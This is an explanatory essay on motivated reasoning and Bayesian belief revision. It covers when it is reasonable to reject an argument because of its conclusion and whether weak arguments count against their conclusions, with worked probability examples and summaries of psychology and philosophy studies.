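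People rated a source as about nine percentage points more likely to be honest when its message suited their party than when it suited the other party, instead of saying 50% in both cases. The two indifferent readers of the death penalty study would not have shown this difference, so Thaler's result is stronger evidence than the ratings in most other experiments that people's wishes affect their judgments.

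The result depends on people giving the guess that Thaler asked for. Suppose someone privately thinks there is a 54.5% chance that the truth lies on the pleasing side of their stated guess. They should then give the pleasing source a 54.5% chance of being honest and the displeasing one 45.5%, a gap of nine points even if wishes had no effect. Thaler paid people for accuracy, so they had a reason not to shade their guesses, but shading this slight would be hard to notice in oneself. On the other hand, the design misses any influence that wishes had on the guess itself, because it treats even a partly wishful first estimate of the crime rate as an ordinary belief. The nine points could therefore be too low as well as too high.

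### Which wishes matter

Thaler used the same design in *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2020) to test whether people resist bad news of every kind. He asked more than 1,500 people about subjects where nearly everybody hopes for the same answer, such as infant mortality and cancer survival. They trusted good news no more than bad news. The experiments were large enough to rule out an effect even a third as big as the one for politics.

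People surely prefer that more cancer patients survive, so wishing a conclusion were false doesn't seem to be enough. The difference may be that the political questions concerned people's own side and the saliva test concerned their own bodies. Hutmacher and colleagues think the most plausible guide to how much motivated reasoning to expect is how closely a conclusion touches a person's identity, though they call for more research to test this. In their example, a coffee drinker who hears that coffee is unhealthy might resist the claim because they enjoy coffee, or because being a coffee drinker is part of how they see themselves. If the second explanation is right, a person who enjoys coffee just as much but doesn't see it as part of who they are should resist less.

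Some evidence points the other way. Hutmacher and colleagues cite experiments in which people showed a similar bias when learning from rewards in abstract tasks unrelated to their identity. The researchers who ran the experiments say it is an open question whether the same mechanism causes both biases.

Even if identity is what matters, it isn't clear which part of it to measure. A person may be sceptical about a climate policy because they oppose it, distrust government in general or are a Republican. A general measure like party can reveal what a person's resistance to several arguments has in common. But some conservatives strongly favour climate policies, and a researcher who knows only their party will expect them to resist arguments they welcome.

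Motivated reasoning seems to be most common when evidence is ambiguous, because people can then interpret it as they like. Hutmacher and colleagues also report that paying people to be accurate, or reminding them to be, reduces it somewhat. This is a further sign that disbelief isn't the whole cause. A payment gives people no new information about crime or the climate, so if it changes their answers, they can't have been simply reporting what they had carefully worked out from their priors. They may have been guessing carelessly, though, or repeating what their side says.

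Researchers also don't know exactly how wanting a conclusion to be true changes people's reasoning. It may change how much they think, so that they accept welcome evidence quickly and examine unwelcome evidence at length. The saliva test fits this idea, as do the longer reading times for arguments people oppose. Or it may change how they think. For example, people may compare a politician they like with other politicians, but one they dislike with an ideal. Both may happen at once, and few experiments can distinguish between the two.

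### A low rating and an unchanged mind

People who rate an unwelcome argument too harshly may still be persuaded by it to some extent. In *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022), Alexander Coppock argues that when people on opposite sides read the same information, both usually shift their views a little in the direction it supports. His experiments with Guess found little sign of a backlash against unwelcome evidence.

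He found this pattern with ordinary arguments too. In *The Long-Lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (2018), Coppock, Emily Ekins and David Kirby randomly assigned people to read one of five newspaper opinion pieces or none. Reading a piece moved people's views about half a standard deviation towards the writer's position, and the effect was still detectable a month later. Democrats, Republicans and independents all moved in the same direction by similar amounts.

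Moving in the same direction doesn't bring people much closer together. If one person gives a claim a 20% chance and another gives it 80%, and both read evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, they end up at 33% and 89%, which narrows the gap from 60 points to 56. An observer who sees them still disagreeing could easily think neither has listened.

Equal shifts also don't prove that both sides gave the evidence equal weight. In this example the doubter moved by 13 points and the believer by 9, because the believer had less room to move. If the doubter had disliked the claim and cut the likelihood ratio from 2 to 1.6, they would also have moved by 9 points. So parallel movement is strong evidence against the idea that people ignore unwelcome arguments or move away from their conclusions, but people could still be giving moderately less weight to arguments they dislike.

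In 2010, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a backfire effect, in which an unwelcome correction strengthens a false belief. Conservatives who read that Iraq had not had weapons of mass destruction became more convinced that it had. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter looked for the effect in *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (2019), with more than 10,100 people and 52 issues, many of them chosen because they were divisive. They found no correction that backfired. Backfires may still happen occasionally, but they are clearly not the usual response to an unwelcome fact.

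Wishes may affect only some stages of reasoning, which would reconcile harsh ratings with these shifts. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a proposal that people have some control over which evidence they look at and how they judge it, but none over how much their belief then changes. On this view, a person can search an argument for weaknesses but can't decide to be unmoved by the strengths they find. Other researchers think people adjust their beliefs more in response to good news than to bad. Critics reply that this result may be a statistical artefact of the experiments, and the dispute continues.

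People can also accept a fact without drawing the conclusion it was meant to support. During the 2016 US presidential campaign, Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood showed people fact-checks of misleading claims by Donald Trump. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2019), they report that the fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, even among Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on people's opinions of him.

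## When is it reasonable to reject an argument because of its conclusion?

Good evidence against a conclusion is a reason to think that an argument for it is bad, but disliking the conclusion is not. If a conclusion is false, every argument for it is unsound. So someone who reads an argument and is still 95% sure that its conclusion is false must be at least 95% sure that the argument is unsound. The philosopher G. E. Moore used this kind of reasoning against sceptics, who argue that we know very little about the world around us.

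### Moore's pencil

In *Four Forms of Scepticism* (1959), Moore discussed Bertrand Russell's view that people can't know for certain even that they are holding a pencil. Moore thought this view depended on four assumptions:

- He does not know about the pencil immediately.
- Its existence does not follow logically from anything he does know immediately.
- If so, his belief in it must rest on an inductive argument or an analogy.
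- Such arguments never give certain knowledge.

Moore accepted the first three of Russell's four assumptions. But he was surer that he knew he was holding a pencil than he was of any of the four, so he kept his claim to know this and rejected the fourth assumption.

A sceptic could complain that Moore assumed what was in dispute. That would be fair if Moore had only been trying to convert the sceptic, but he was also deciding what to believe himself. Someone who sees that four statements conflict with a fifth has to give up at least one of them. It seems reasonable to give up the one with the least support, even if someone else used it as a premise.

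Philosophers call a claim a "Moorean fact" if it is so secure that it justifies rejecting any philosophical argument against it. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization*, Kelly gives the example of Zeno, who argued in ancient Greece that motion is impossible. Zeno's contemporaries probably didn't know enough mathematics to find his mistake, but they could see things moving, so they were right to blame their failure to find a flaw on their own ignorance.

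Kelly thinks such cases are exceptions and that this way of reasoning is not legitimate in general. A feeling of certainty is a weak reason to reject a conclusion, since someone who believes the Earth is flat may feel as certain as Moore did. Moore's reply is therefore only as good as a person's reasons for disbelieving the conclusion.

### How much doubt the premises must share

Moore compared the conclusion with the premises by asking himself how sure he was of each. Probability theory makes the comparison exact. Call the uncertainty of a statement 1 minus its probability. Edgington (1995), in *The Logic of Uncertainty*, explains the rule for valid arguments:

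*uncertainty of the conclusion ≤ sum of the uncertainties of the premises*

She proves it with a matchbox. Suppose a box 1 unit long contains two broken matches, 0.9 and 0.8 units long, both lying lengthwise. Their lengths add up to 1.7, so they must overlap by at least 0.7. Let the length of each match be the probability of a premise. The overlap is the probability that both premises are true, and since the argument is valid, the conclusion must be at least that probable. Its uncertainty is therefore at most 0.3, the sum of the premises' uncertainties, 0.1 and 0.2. The same step works for a third premise if the first two are treated as a single statement.

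With three premises at 0.95 each, the uncertainties add up to 0.15, so the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.85. A reader who gives the conclusion only 0.10 can't consistently accept those figures. For that reader, the conclusion's uncertainty is 0.90, so the premises' uncertainties must add up to at least 0.90. That is an average of at least 0.30 each, so the premises' average probability can be no more than 0.70.

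The reader can divide this doubt among the premises in different ways. If two of the premises each have a probability of 0.95, the third can have at most 0.20, and the reader now knows which premise to examine. The probabilities can average 0.70 only if no two premises are ever false together. If the premises are independent and equally probable, each can have a probability of at most about 0.46.

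The rule applies only to valid arguments, and it can be hard to tell whether an argument is valid. In Edgington's example, you are 90% confident that Mary will outscore John in a test and 80% confident that John will outscore Sue. To be consistent, you must be at least 70% confident that Mary will outscore Sue. But if those figures are instead your confidence that Mary will beat John at tennis and that John will beat Sue, you can consistently give any probability to Mary beating Sue, because players sometimes lose to people they are expected to beat.

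The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits Patrick Suppes with establishing the rule in 1966. It adds that the conclusion's uncertainty can be as high as the full sum of the premises' uncertainties if the premises are consistent and the argument needs all of them. The sum should include only the premises the argument needs. Otherwise, adding an irrelevant guess could appear to weaken the argument.

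The rule barely limits how much someone can doubt the conclusion of a long argument. If twenty premises each have a probability of 0.95, their uncertainties add up to 1, so the conclusion could have any probability, including zero. In the extreme case of a million-ticket lottery, you can be almost certain that any given ticket will lose while knowing that one will win. Similarly, someone who writes a long book may believe every sentence in it and still be sure that it contains a mistake. So a reader can consistently find every step of a long argument probable and reject its conclusion, without having any idea which step is false.

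People partly respect limits of this kind when they judge arguments. Researchers studying belief bias usually tell people to assume the premises, but Evans, Thompson and Over (2015), in *Uncertain deduction and conditional reasoning*, argue that most everyday inference starts from beliefs people hold with more or less confidence. They think psychologists should ask people how probable they find both the premises and the conclusions. In *What remains of "belief bias" once we generalise logic to probabilities?* (2020), Cruz, Hayes and colleagues tested whether people's inferences about if-then arguments were coherent, meaning they obeyed the rules of probability. For most of the arguments, people were coherent more often than chance would predict, whether or not the premises were believable. When they broke the rules, they mostly did so by having too little confidence in arguments with unbelievable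 premises.

By this standard, people who refuse to conclude that whales can walk may be making no logical mistake. They doubt the premise that all mammals can walk, and are wrong only if they were told to assume it. But doing better than chance is an easy test to pass, and the underconfidence that Cruz and colleagues found looks like a remnant of belief bias.

### Judging a study by its result

A scientific study usually makes a conclusion more probable without proving it, so a reader can doubt the result without rejecting any premise. The reader may instead doubt that the study was done well. Koehler (1993), in *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality*, found that scientists do this too. In a laboratory experiment, advanced science graduate students rated research reports more highly when the reports agreed with their beliefs, and the size of the difference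 depended on how strong those beliefs were.

Koehler also surveyed scientists on opposite sides of a real controversy, over extrasensory perception, as described in the blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013). Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30% replied. Most received one version of a made-up report on a ganzfeld experiment, in which one person tries to send information to another by telepathy. The study in the report was either well or badly designed, for example in how it separated sender and receiver, and its result was either positive or negative. Both groups gave higher ratings to reports that agreed with their views. The effect seemed larger among the sceptics, but the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

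Koehler also asked for written comments. Most were negative, and the well-designed studies did not receive significantly fewer negative comments than the badly designed ones. Sceptics' comments, however, were less critical of the better design. The blogger suggests that some sceptics may have given a study a low mark because of its result and then been unable to justify the mark in detail.

Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, count Koehler's paper among those in which people seem to follow proper principles for revising beliefs. The two imaginary readers of a death penalty study, each 80% sure of their view, show why. After hearing that the study had found deterrence, the believer in deterrence gave it a 60% chance of being well done, and the doubter gave it 34%. If they had been 95% sure, the figures would have been 63% and 22%. So stronger beliefs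 can reasonably lead to a larger gap in ratings.

The two readers should still agree about how strongly the study supports deterrence. Both assumed that half of such studies are well done and right 90% of the time, and that the rest are right 50% of the time. So if the death penalty works, a study of unknown quality has a 70% chance of finding that it does. If it doesn't work, the chance of that finding is 30%. The likelihood ratio is therefore 7 to 3 for both readers. The believer's confidence that the death penalty works should rise from 80% to about 90%, and the doubter's from 20% to about 37%. The doubter may call the study poor because of its result, but should still raise their confidence by that much.

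The researchers who ran the Stanford experiment on the death penalty also thought people could reasonably give more credence to studies that fit a well-supported view. Kelly objects that what it is reasonable to believe would then depend on the order in which a person happened to read the evidence, and that it shouldn't. Suppose a person first reads several studies that find a deterrent effect, comes to believe in it, and gives less weight to later studies that find none. They would have ended up less confident in deterrence if they had read the same studies in reverse order.

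This is a good objection to people who settle on a view and then mark down later evidence, but it doesn't apply to the two readers above. If they read a study that found no deterrence, its ratio of 3 to 7 cancels the first study's ratio. The believer returns to 80% and the doubter to 20%, whichever study they read first. They also change their opinion of the first study when they read the second, which someone who marks down only later evidence would not do.

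### Using the same doubt twice

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a pill improves memory, so her prior odds are 1 to 9. She then hears that people who took the pill in a test remembered more. An independent laboratory would get this result 80% of the time if the pill worked and 20% of the time if it didn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Her odds should rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

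Instead, she reasons that the pill probably doesn't work, so the test can't have been much good. She therefore treats the ratio as 1.5, and her probability rises only to 0.14. She makes the same mistake Ana made with the café, because the prior odds of 1 to 9 already included all her doubts about the pill.

The lower ratio would be correct if she had reason to doubt the source. Suppose she doesn't know who ran the test, and thinks it equally likely to have been the independent laboratory or the pill's manufacturer, which would announce a good result whether or not the pill worked. She would then expect to hear of a good result 90% of the time if the pill works and 60% of the time if it doesn't. The ratio is therefore 1.5, and she should put the probability that the pill works at 0.14.

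She reaches the same number in both cases, but in the second she discounts the test because of what she knows about manufacturers. She could have worked out how much to discount it before she learned the result.

An improbable result can also make a source look worse. After hearing that the pill worked, she should raise the chance that the manufacturer ran the test from 50% to 79%, because the laboratory was much less likely to report a good result. The ratio of 1.5 already allows for this, so if she lowers it further because the source now looks suspicious, she will again be counting her doubt twice.

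*Of preferences and priors* reports four studies, with 4,010 participants in total, in which Celniker and Ditto compared ratings from people who did and didn't know a study's result. They count the influence of both wishes and prior beliefs as bias. That seems right for wishes, but for prior beliefs it depends on what people did next, since the believer and the doubter above would also have changed their ratings on learning the result, without making a mistake.

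### When the same evidence should move people apart

Doubts about sources can even make it reasonable for two people to draw opposite conclusions from the same evidence. Jern and colleagues give the example of Alice and Bob, who glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones and agree that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the better player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black, so he concludes that Jones is better.

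They apply the same idea to the death penalty. Suppose that when most experts are right about deterrence, a study gets the right answer 90% of the time. When most experts are wrong, their bias affects the research so much that a study is no better than a coin toss. These are the chances that a study will find deterrence:

| | Most experts believe in deterrence | Most experts don't |
|---|---|---|
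| **The death penalty deters murder** | 90% | 50% |
| **It doesn't** | 50% | 10% |

Alice is 80% sure that the death penalty deters murder and 80% sure that most experts disagree with her. Bob is 80% sure that it doesn't, and he also thinks most experts disagree with him. They both read one study that found deterrence and one that found none. Those two results have a probability of 0.25 (0.5 × 0.5) if the experts are wrong, but only 0.09 (0.9 × 0.1) if they are right, so the mixed results suggest that the experts are wrong. Because Alice and Bob each think the experts disagree with them, Alice's confidence in deterrence rises from 80% to 88%, while Bob's falls from 20% to 12%.

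Neither Alice nor Bob has made an error in probability, but the example needs unusual assumptions. They must disagree about what most experts think, and each must expect to be in the minority. Jern and colleagues don't claim that the Stanford students thought like this, only that the data can't rule it out. They also tried random probabilities in three kinds of model where opposite movement is possible, and it occurred in between 5% and 12% of cases. Most before-and-after measurements in studies like the Stanford one show no such movement, so the model may justify something that people rarely do.

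It still shows that a low prior alone can't justify becoming less confident of a claim after reading evidence for it. If two people agree about how probable the evidence is under each hypothesis, and differ only in how probable they think the hypotheses are, the evidence must move them in the same direction. Someone who moves the other way needs a further belief, such as one about who produced the evidence. When people have such beliefs, more evidence won't necessarily bring them together. *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting* argues that even an endless supply of shared evidence doesn't guarantee that ideally rational people will avoid polarization.

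### Looking harder for flaws

The experiments on reading times and objections found that people usually look harder for flaws in an argument when they doubt its conclusion. Kelly defends this with two versions of a story about Cebes, a character in Plato, who doesn't believe that people have immortal souls. Socrates gives him an argument that they do. In one version, Cebes reasons that the conclusion is false, so the argument must contain a mistake, and he doesn't look for it. In the other, his disbelief makes him study the argument closely, and he notices that Socrates has used a word in two senses, which he would otherwise have missed.

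In both versions, Cebes wouldn't have rejected the argument if he hadn't already disbelieved its conclusion. But in the version where he finds the ambiguity, his reason for rejecting the argument is the ambiguity, which would be just as good a reason if a believer in immortal souls had found it. Kelly makes the same point about wishes. The philosopher Robert Nozick admitted that he looked for flaws in arguments against free will because he wanted to have free will. If he found a real flaw, it was a good reason to reject the argument regardless of his motive.

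Kelly thinks how long to spend on an argument is a practical question. The answer may depend on things unrelated to whether the conclusion is true, such as whether you have a plane to catch. He also points out that scientists spend far more effort on results that conflict with an accepted theory than on results that fit it, and few people think this makes science irrational.

Extra effort can also produce a new explanation of the evidence. Suppose a state with the death penalty has fewer murders than a neighbouring state without it. Someone who believes in deterrence already has an explanation and is likely to stop there. Someone who doubts it will probably look for another explanation, and if they find a plausible one, they should give the lower murder rate less weight. Both people have the same figures, but they can reasonably draw different conclusions because they know of different explanations.

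But each side then collects alternative explanations only for the other side's evidence. Kelly compares this to having a friend who tells you every bad thing about a man called Leopold and none of the good. You can reasonably think badly of Leopold until you learn that your friend has been selective, and then you have to adjust your opinion. Similarly, people who know that they search harder for flaws in one side's evidence should be less confident in the beliefs this favors. Kelly thinks this applies to anyone who has read his paper, but he doesn't give a method for working out how much less confident they should be.

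Dorst (2023), in *Rational Polarization*, argues that it can be rational for people who know all this to drift in a predictable direction. His example is the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who in 1961 was choosing between Oxford and Harvard for graduate school. Most students at Oxford accepted a philosophical distinction that most at Harvard rejected. Cohen had no opinion, but he could predict what he would come to think at each place. Such a predictable shift can't be rational in standard Bayesian models, including the one about Alice and Bob. In those models, if you expect the evidence to make you more confident of something on average, you should already be more confident of it.

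Dorst's explanation relies on ambiguous evidence, which people can't be sure how to interpret. Suppose you see a string of letters with gaps, and there is a 50% chance that it can be completed to make an English word. If you find a word, you can be certain that there is one. If you don't, either there is no word or you have missed it, so Dorst thinks you should stay fairly close to 50%. On average, your confidence that there is a word will go up, although you expect each search to make you more accurate. He argues that looking for flaws can work the same way, because a flaw is clear once you find it, while failing to find one is ambiguous.

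How far confidence drifts depends on how well people know their own abilities. Suppose you are 50% confident that a puzzle has a solution, and you know that you solve 60% of the puzzles that have one. If you find nothing, your confidence should drop to about 29%, which keeps your average confidence across successes and failures at 50%. The average drifts when people don't know how often they miss solutions and so lower their confidence too little after failing. Dorst is probably right that people seldom know how good they are at finding flaws. Even so, someone who expected to find a flaw, looked carefully and found nothing should be less sure that there is one.

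### The dogmatism paradox

The reader who cut the ratio for the memory pill from 4 to 1.5 still gave the test some weight. Saul Kripke described a line of reasoning that seems to justify giving unwelcome evidence no weight at all, and Gilbert Harman published the first discussion of it in his book *Thought* (1973). Using belief in deterrence as the example, it goes like this:

1. I am justified in believing that the death penalty deters murder.
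2. If it does, then any evidence that it doesn't is misleading.
3. So I am justified in believing that any such evidence is misleading.
4. It is sensible to ignore misleading evidence.
5. So I may ignore any evidence that the death penalty doesn't deter murder.

Some people do reason like this. Kelly retells a story from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, whose friend begged him not to read a certain newspaper in case it changed his mind about free trade. Peirce already believed in free trade and didn't want to believe anything false, so the friend saw no point in taking the risk.

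Harman's solution is that the justification may not last. Before I see any contrary evidence, I can be justified in thinking that any that turns up will be misleading. But once it turns up, I may no longer be justified in believing in deterrence, in which case I have lost my reason to call the evidence misleading. For example, if I am 95% sure that the death penalty deters crime, I should be 95% sure that this will still be true whatever I read. If I then read evidence against it with a likelihood ratio of 10, my confidence should fall to 66%. I can then be only 66% sure that the evidence is misleading, which is too little to justify ignoring it.

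Kelly also applies his objection about order here. If two equally reliable experts disagree, and I believe the first one I consult and then dismiss the second as misleading, my opinion depends on the order in which I consulted them.

### Dismissing an argument one can't refute

Harman showed that people can lose their justification when they meet contrary evidence, but not that they always do. Jeremy Fantl builds on this in *The Limitations of the Open Mind* (2018). He argues that a person can study an argument, find every step convincing, fail to find a flaw, and still know that the conclusion is false and the argument therefore misleading. Fantl thinks this person should not be open-minded towards the argument, because on his account that would include being willing to lose confidence in their view because of it.

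His case is most convincing where plausible arguments for false conclusions are easy to find. Many people have seen a short proof that 1 equals 2, which hides a division by zero. Someone who can't spot the error should still believe that 1 and 2 are different numbers, and needn't be any less sure of it.

Finding no flaw in an argument should raise a reader's confidence in its conclusion more if the reader is good at finding flaws. Suppose a novice and an expert both give a conclusion a 5% chance, and assume for simplicity that arguments for true conclusions have no flaws. The novice would miss the flaw in 90% of arguments for false conclusions, and the expert in 20%. If the novice finds no flaw, the likelihood ratio is only about 1.1 and the conclusion's probability rises to about 5.5%, so the novice can reasonably remain almost as doubtful as before. If the expert finds no flaw, the ratio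 is 5 and the probability rises to about 21%, which is too large a change for the expert to ignore.

Small changes can add up. If the novice reads ten different arguments for the conclusion and can't find a flaw in any of them, the probability should rise from 5% to about 13%, provided that missing one flaw doesn't make missing the others more likely. Somebody who dismisses each argument because it changes the probability so little will stay at 5%.

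Another objection to Fantl is that people who are wrong often feel that they know. He lets people dismiss an argument only if they really do know its conclusion is false, but someone with a confident false belief will think they qualify and will lose a chance to correct it. Fantl could answer that people can misapply almost any advice about knowledge. That seems fair as a defence of his theory, but it doesn't help people much in deciding which arguments to dismiss. They would do better to ask how they came by their belief and how often people with similar grounds turn out to be wrong.

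Fantl also thinks that people who are closed to an argument should sometimes refuse to discuss it, because they may mislead the other person by appearing ready to change their minds. They could avoid this by saying at the start that they don't expect to be persuaded.

### What to say when the conclusion seems false

Suppose an engineer argues that a bridge will collapse within a year. A resident who knows that very few bridges collapse gives this a 2% chance. She reads the argument, can't find anything wrong with it and still thinks the bridge will probably stand. She can reasonably say that she doubts the conclusion and suspects one of the premises is false, but doesn't know which. She can also reasonably decide that she has no time to look into it further. But she can't reasonably say that the engineer has made a mistake in his calculations, because she hasn't found one.

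This matters most when other people rely on what she says. If five residents with the same 2% prior each tell the mayor that the argument is flawed, the mayor will think that five people have checked it and found errors, when they have only reported the same prior five times. If they say instead that bridges rarely collapse, the mayor can ask whether that is true of bridges this old. The same goes for someone who thinks AI is very unlikely to cause human extinction and can't find a flaw in an argument that it will.

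Strong evidence can also raise a low prior a lot. If the engineer's measurements are 50 times more probable when a bridge is about to fail than when it isn't, the resident should raise her estimate from 2% to about 50%. Even before she sees the measurements, a 2% chance that the bridge will collapse with people on it is reason enough to have somebody inspect it.

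## Does a bad argument count against its conclusion?

A bad argument is usually not evidence for or against its conclusion. But it does count against the conclusion if you would have expected a better argument had the conclusion been true, for instance because a well-informed advocate has given their best case.

Suppose the resident who doubts that the bridge will collapse goes through the engineer's calculations and finds that he used the wrong figure for the strength of the steel. She can now say that his argument is flawed. But if she adds that the bridge is therefore safe, she commits the argument from fallacy:

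1. If the engineer's argument is sound, the bridge will collapse.
2. His argument is not sound.
3. So the bridge will not collapse.

Both premises are true, but the argument is invalid. Logicians call its form "denying the antecedent", because the second premise denies the "if" part of the first. "If Rex is a poodle, he is a dog; Rex is not a poodle; so Rex is not a dog" has the same form, but Rex may be a terrier. Similarly, the bridge may be about to collapse because of rust that the engineer never mentioned.

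Someone who notices the resident's mistake can easily commit the argument from fallacy too, by saying that her reasoning is fallacious and so the bridge will collapse.

### Returning to the earlier probability

People who learn that an argument is worthless should go back to the probability they would have given its conclusion without it. Suppose Carla thinks there is a 0.2 chance that her town's mayor will resign this year. She then reads that he has been looking at houses abroad, which she considers four times as likely if he is going to resign than if he isn't. Her odds go from 1:4 to 4:4, a probability of 0.5. The next day she learns that the report was about another man with the same name, so she should return to 0.2. If she drops to 0, she is treating the loss of one reason to expect a resignation as proof that there won't be one.

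A flawed argument may still have some force. If the mayor really was looking at houses, but only at holiday cottages, Carla might lower the likelihood ratio from 4 to 2. Her probability would then be 0.33.

Suppose she had also heard, separately, that the deputy mayor was raising money for a campaign, and that this too had a likelihood ratio of 4. With both pieces of evidence, her probability would have been 0.8. Losing the story about the houses should take her back to 0.5, because she still has the story about the deputy. But if both stories came from a journalist who turns out to invent things, she should go back to 0.2.

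Sometimes the discovery that refutes an argument is also evidence against its conclusion. Suppose Ana, who initially thought there was a 10% chance that the café had gone out of business, had learned that the dark windows belonged to the shop next door and that the café's lights were on. By her own estimates, the lights would be on 10% of the time if the café had gone out of business and 85% of the time if it hadn't. Her probability should therefore fall to about 1%. The lights justify this drop, so she should have reached the same figure even if she had never made the bad argument.

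### An advocate's best case

A football club wants a town to pay for a new stadium, and a councillor thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the stadium would earn back its cost. The club's finance director has studied the question for two years. She presents her best case to the council, and it is weak. The councillor thinks there was a 0.3 chance of hearing a case this weak if the stadium would pay for itself, and a 0.8 chance if it wouldn't. The probability that it will pay for itself is now:

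*(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.27*

If the councillor had heard the same bad argument for the stadium from a random passer-by, he should hardly have changed his mind. Most people know little about stadium finances and would argue badly for the stadium whether or not it was a good investment. If the chance of a bad argument is 0.78 when the stadium is a good investment and 0.80 when it isn't, his probability that it is a good investment falls only from 0.50 to 0.49.

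The finance director's weak case is informative because she would probably have known about any better evidence and wanted to use it. It would be less informative if she had only three minutes to speak, or if the best figures were confidential. Even under good conditions, the councillor should end up at 0.27, far from certain that the stadium would lose money.

He also needs to avoid counting the same weakness more than once. Suppose ten supporters of the stadium repeat the director's case to him. They are only passing on what she said, so his probability that the stadium will pay for itself should stay near 0.27. If he treated each of them as a separate expert with a separate best case, he would put the odds at about 1 to 48,000.

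Who chose the argument also matters. An opponent of the stadium who describes "the case for it" may pick the weakest argument available, even if strong ones exist. The psychologist Steven Sloman has suggested that emphasising the other side's weakest argument might undermine its position (Brown University, 2011). This shouldn't work on listeners who know how the speaker chose the argument.

### Faint praise

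People seem to draw conclusions from what an informed speaker leaves out. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Damned by Faint Praise*, gave 95 students at Cardiff University a made-up application from James Driver, who wanted to study mathematics at Newcastle University. The students rated from 0 to 100 whether the university should accept him, both before and after reading a reference.

Some students read a reference from the teacher who had taught James maths throughout his last two years at school. It said only that he was punctual and tried to look smart. Others read the same words from a tutor who met James once a term. A third group read a glowing account of his mathematical ability from the maths teacher, rated him, and then read that he was punctual and tried to look smart.

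Ratings fell when the maths teacher offered only the faint praise. The same praise raised ratings when it came after the glowing account, and made no reliable difference when it came from the tutor. The average changes were small, less than 8 points on the 100-point scale. The difference between the teacher and the tutor was only just statistically significant on a one-tailed test.

Harris and his colleagues explain the drop as an argument from ignorance, which infers something from a lack of evidence. If a timetable doesn't list Oxford, you can infer that the train won't stop there, because timetables list every stop. A reference is less complete than a timetable, but a maths teacher would probably mention that a student was good at maths. In their model, faint praise lowers belief when the teacher is less likely to say nothing about James's ability if he is good than if he isn't:

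*P(no mention of ability | James is good at maths) < P(no mention of ability | he isn't)*

These probabilities play the same role as the councillor's 0.3 and 0.8.

The students also estimated these probabilities. Of the 62 who read only the faint praise and gave estimates, 58 gave estimates that satisfied the inequality. None of the other four lowered their rating, but four people are too few to test the model. The estimates of most students who read the tutor's reference must also have satisfied the inequality, but their ratings didn't reliably fall, so the size of the difference between the two probabilities presumably matters. The ratings the model predicted from each student's estimates correlated at 0.43 with the students' actual ratings, a respectable result for a model that the researchers couldn't adjust to fit the data. The researchers gave the same explanation in a later article,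 *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (2013).

Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins (2021), in *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect*, tested the idea with a game in which everyone knew how strong the evidence could be. Two contestants see five sticks, each between 1 and 9 inches long, that are hidden from a judge. One contestant wins if the judge decides that the sticks average more than 5 inches, and the other wins if the judge decides they average less. Each may show the judge one stick.

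Suppose the contestant arguing for "longer" shows a 6-inch stick. If he picked it at random and all lengths are equally likely, the other four should average about 5 inches, so the overall average is probably about 5.2. But if he showed his longest stick, the other four are at most 6 inches long and should average about 3.5, for an overall average of about 4. So if his longest stick is only slightly longer than 5 inches, it is evidence that the average is shorter than 5.

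The researchers first asked 723 people which stick they thought a contestant would show. About two thirds expected the one that best supported the contestant's case. Everyone then acted as the judge, giving ratings on a scale where 50 was neutral. Those who had expected the strongest evidence gave the contestant's side an average rating of 34.7 after seeing a weak stick, such as the 6-inch one. The others gave an average of 50.1, so they hardly reacted to the stick.

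Barnett and his colleagues didn't randomly assign people's expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they thought about the game. Asking about the contestants first may also have encouraged people to think about the contestants' motives. A model that accounted for each person's expectations fitted the ratings best, but its advantage over models that didn't was small compared with the uncertainty. Still, we would expect this result if people lower their belief because they think a motivated speaker had nothing better to show.

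### When weak evidence backfires

Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman described a similar pattern in 2011, but thought it was a mistake. In one of their questions, people read that hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, then estimated the chance that such cars would make up at least a fifth of American cars by 2025. Some also read that the Senate had passed a bill with a $250 tax credit for buyers. They gave lower estimates, although other people who saw the sentence about the tax credit by itself rated it as evidence in favour. Fernbach and his colleagues called this the weak evidence effect.

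They found it in bets as well. Before the 2010 congressional elections, people could take $10 for certain or choose to receive $30 if the Republicans won the House of Representatives. The gamble is worth more on average to anyone who thinks the chance of a Republican win is above one in three. People who first read that a newspaper had endorsed a Republican candidate in a close race (in Colorado, according to New Hampshire Public Radio, 2013) were less likely to choose the gamble. People were also less willing to bet that milk in a fridge would spoil by a certain date if they had read that the power had been off for half an hour.

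Fernbach and his colleagues think that people who read about a weak cause concentrate on it and forget about other causes. Someone who reads about the tax credit thinks about whether $250 will persuade people to buy an electric car, and forgets that petrol may become more expensive. People who read nothing about causes think of better ones themselves.

Readers may instead have taken the weak evidence as a sign that nothing stronger existed, as with James's reference. The researchers report that their second experiment ruled this out, but commenters on *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, an online post about the paper, were not convinced. One argued that people generally give the best evidence they have, even on factual matters. Another thought the small tax credit showed that Congress had little enthusiasm for electric cars, which would make the sentence bad news for the cars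 after all.

That second objection applies to the tax credit but not to the milk. A short power cut can't make milk less likely to spoil, and nobody in the question is trying to persuade anyone that it will. Forgetting other causes therefore plausibly explains at least some of the results. Barnett and colleagues point out that both explanations could be right. Fernbach told ABC News (2011) that all five experiments called for quick, intuitive judgments, so the effect may be weaker when people have time to think of other causes.

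A listener who believes a conclusion less after hearing a weak argument for it may be justified if the speaker could be expected to have a better one. If the argument only made the listener forget their other reasons, they should go back to the probability they had before.

### Has anyone tested the argument from fallacy?

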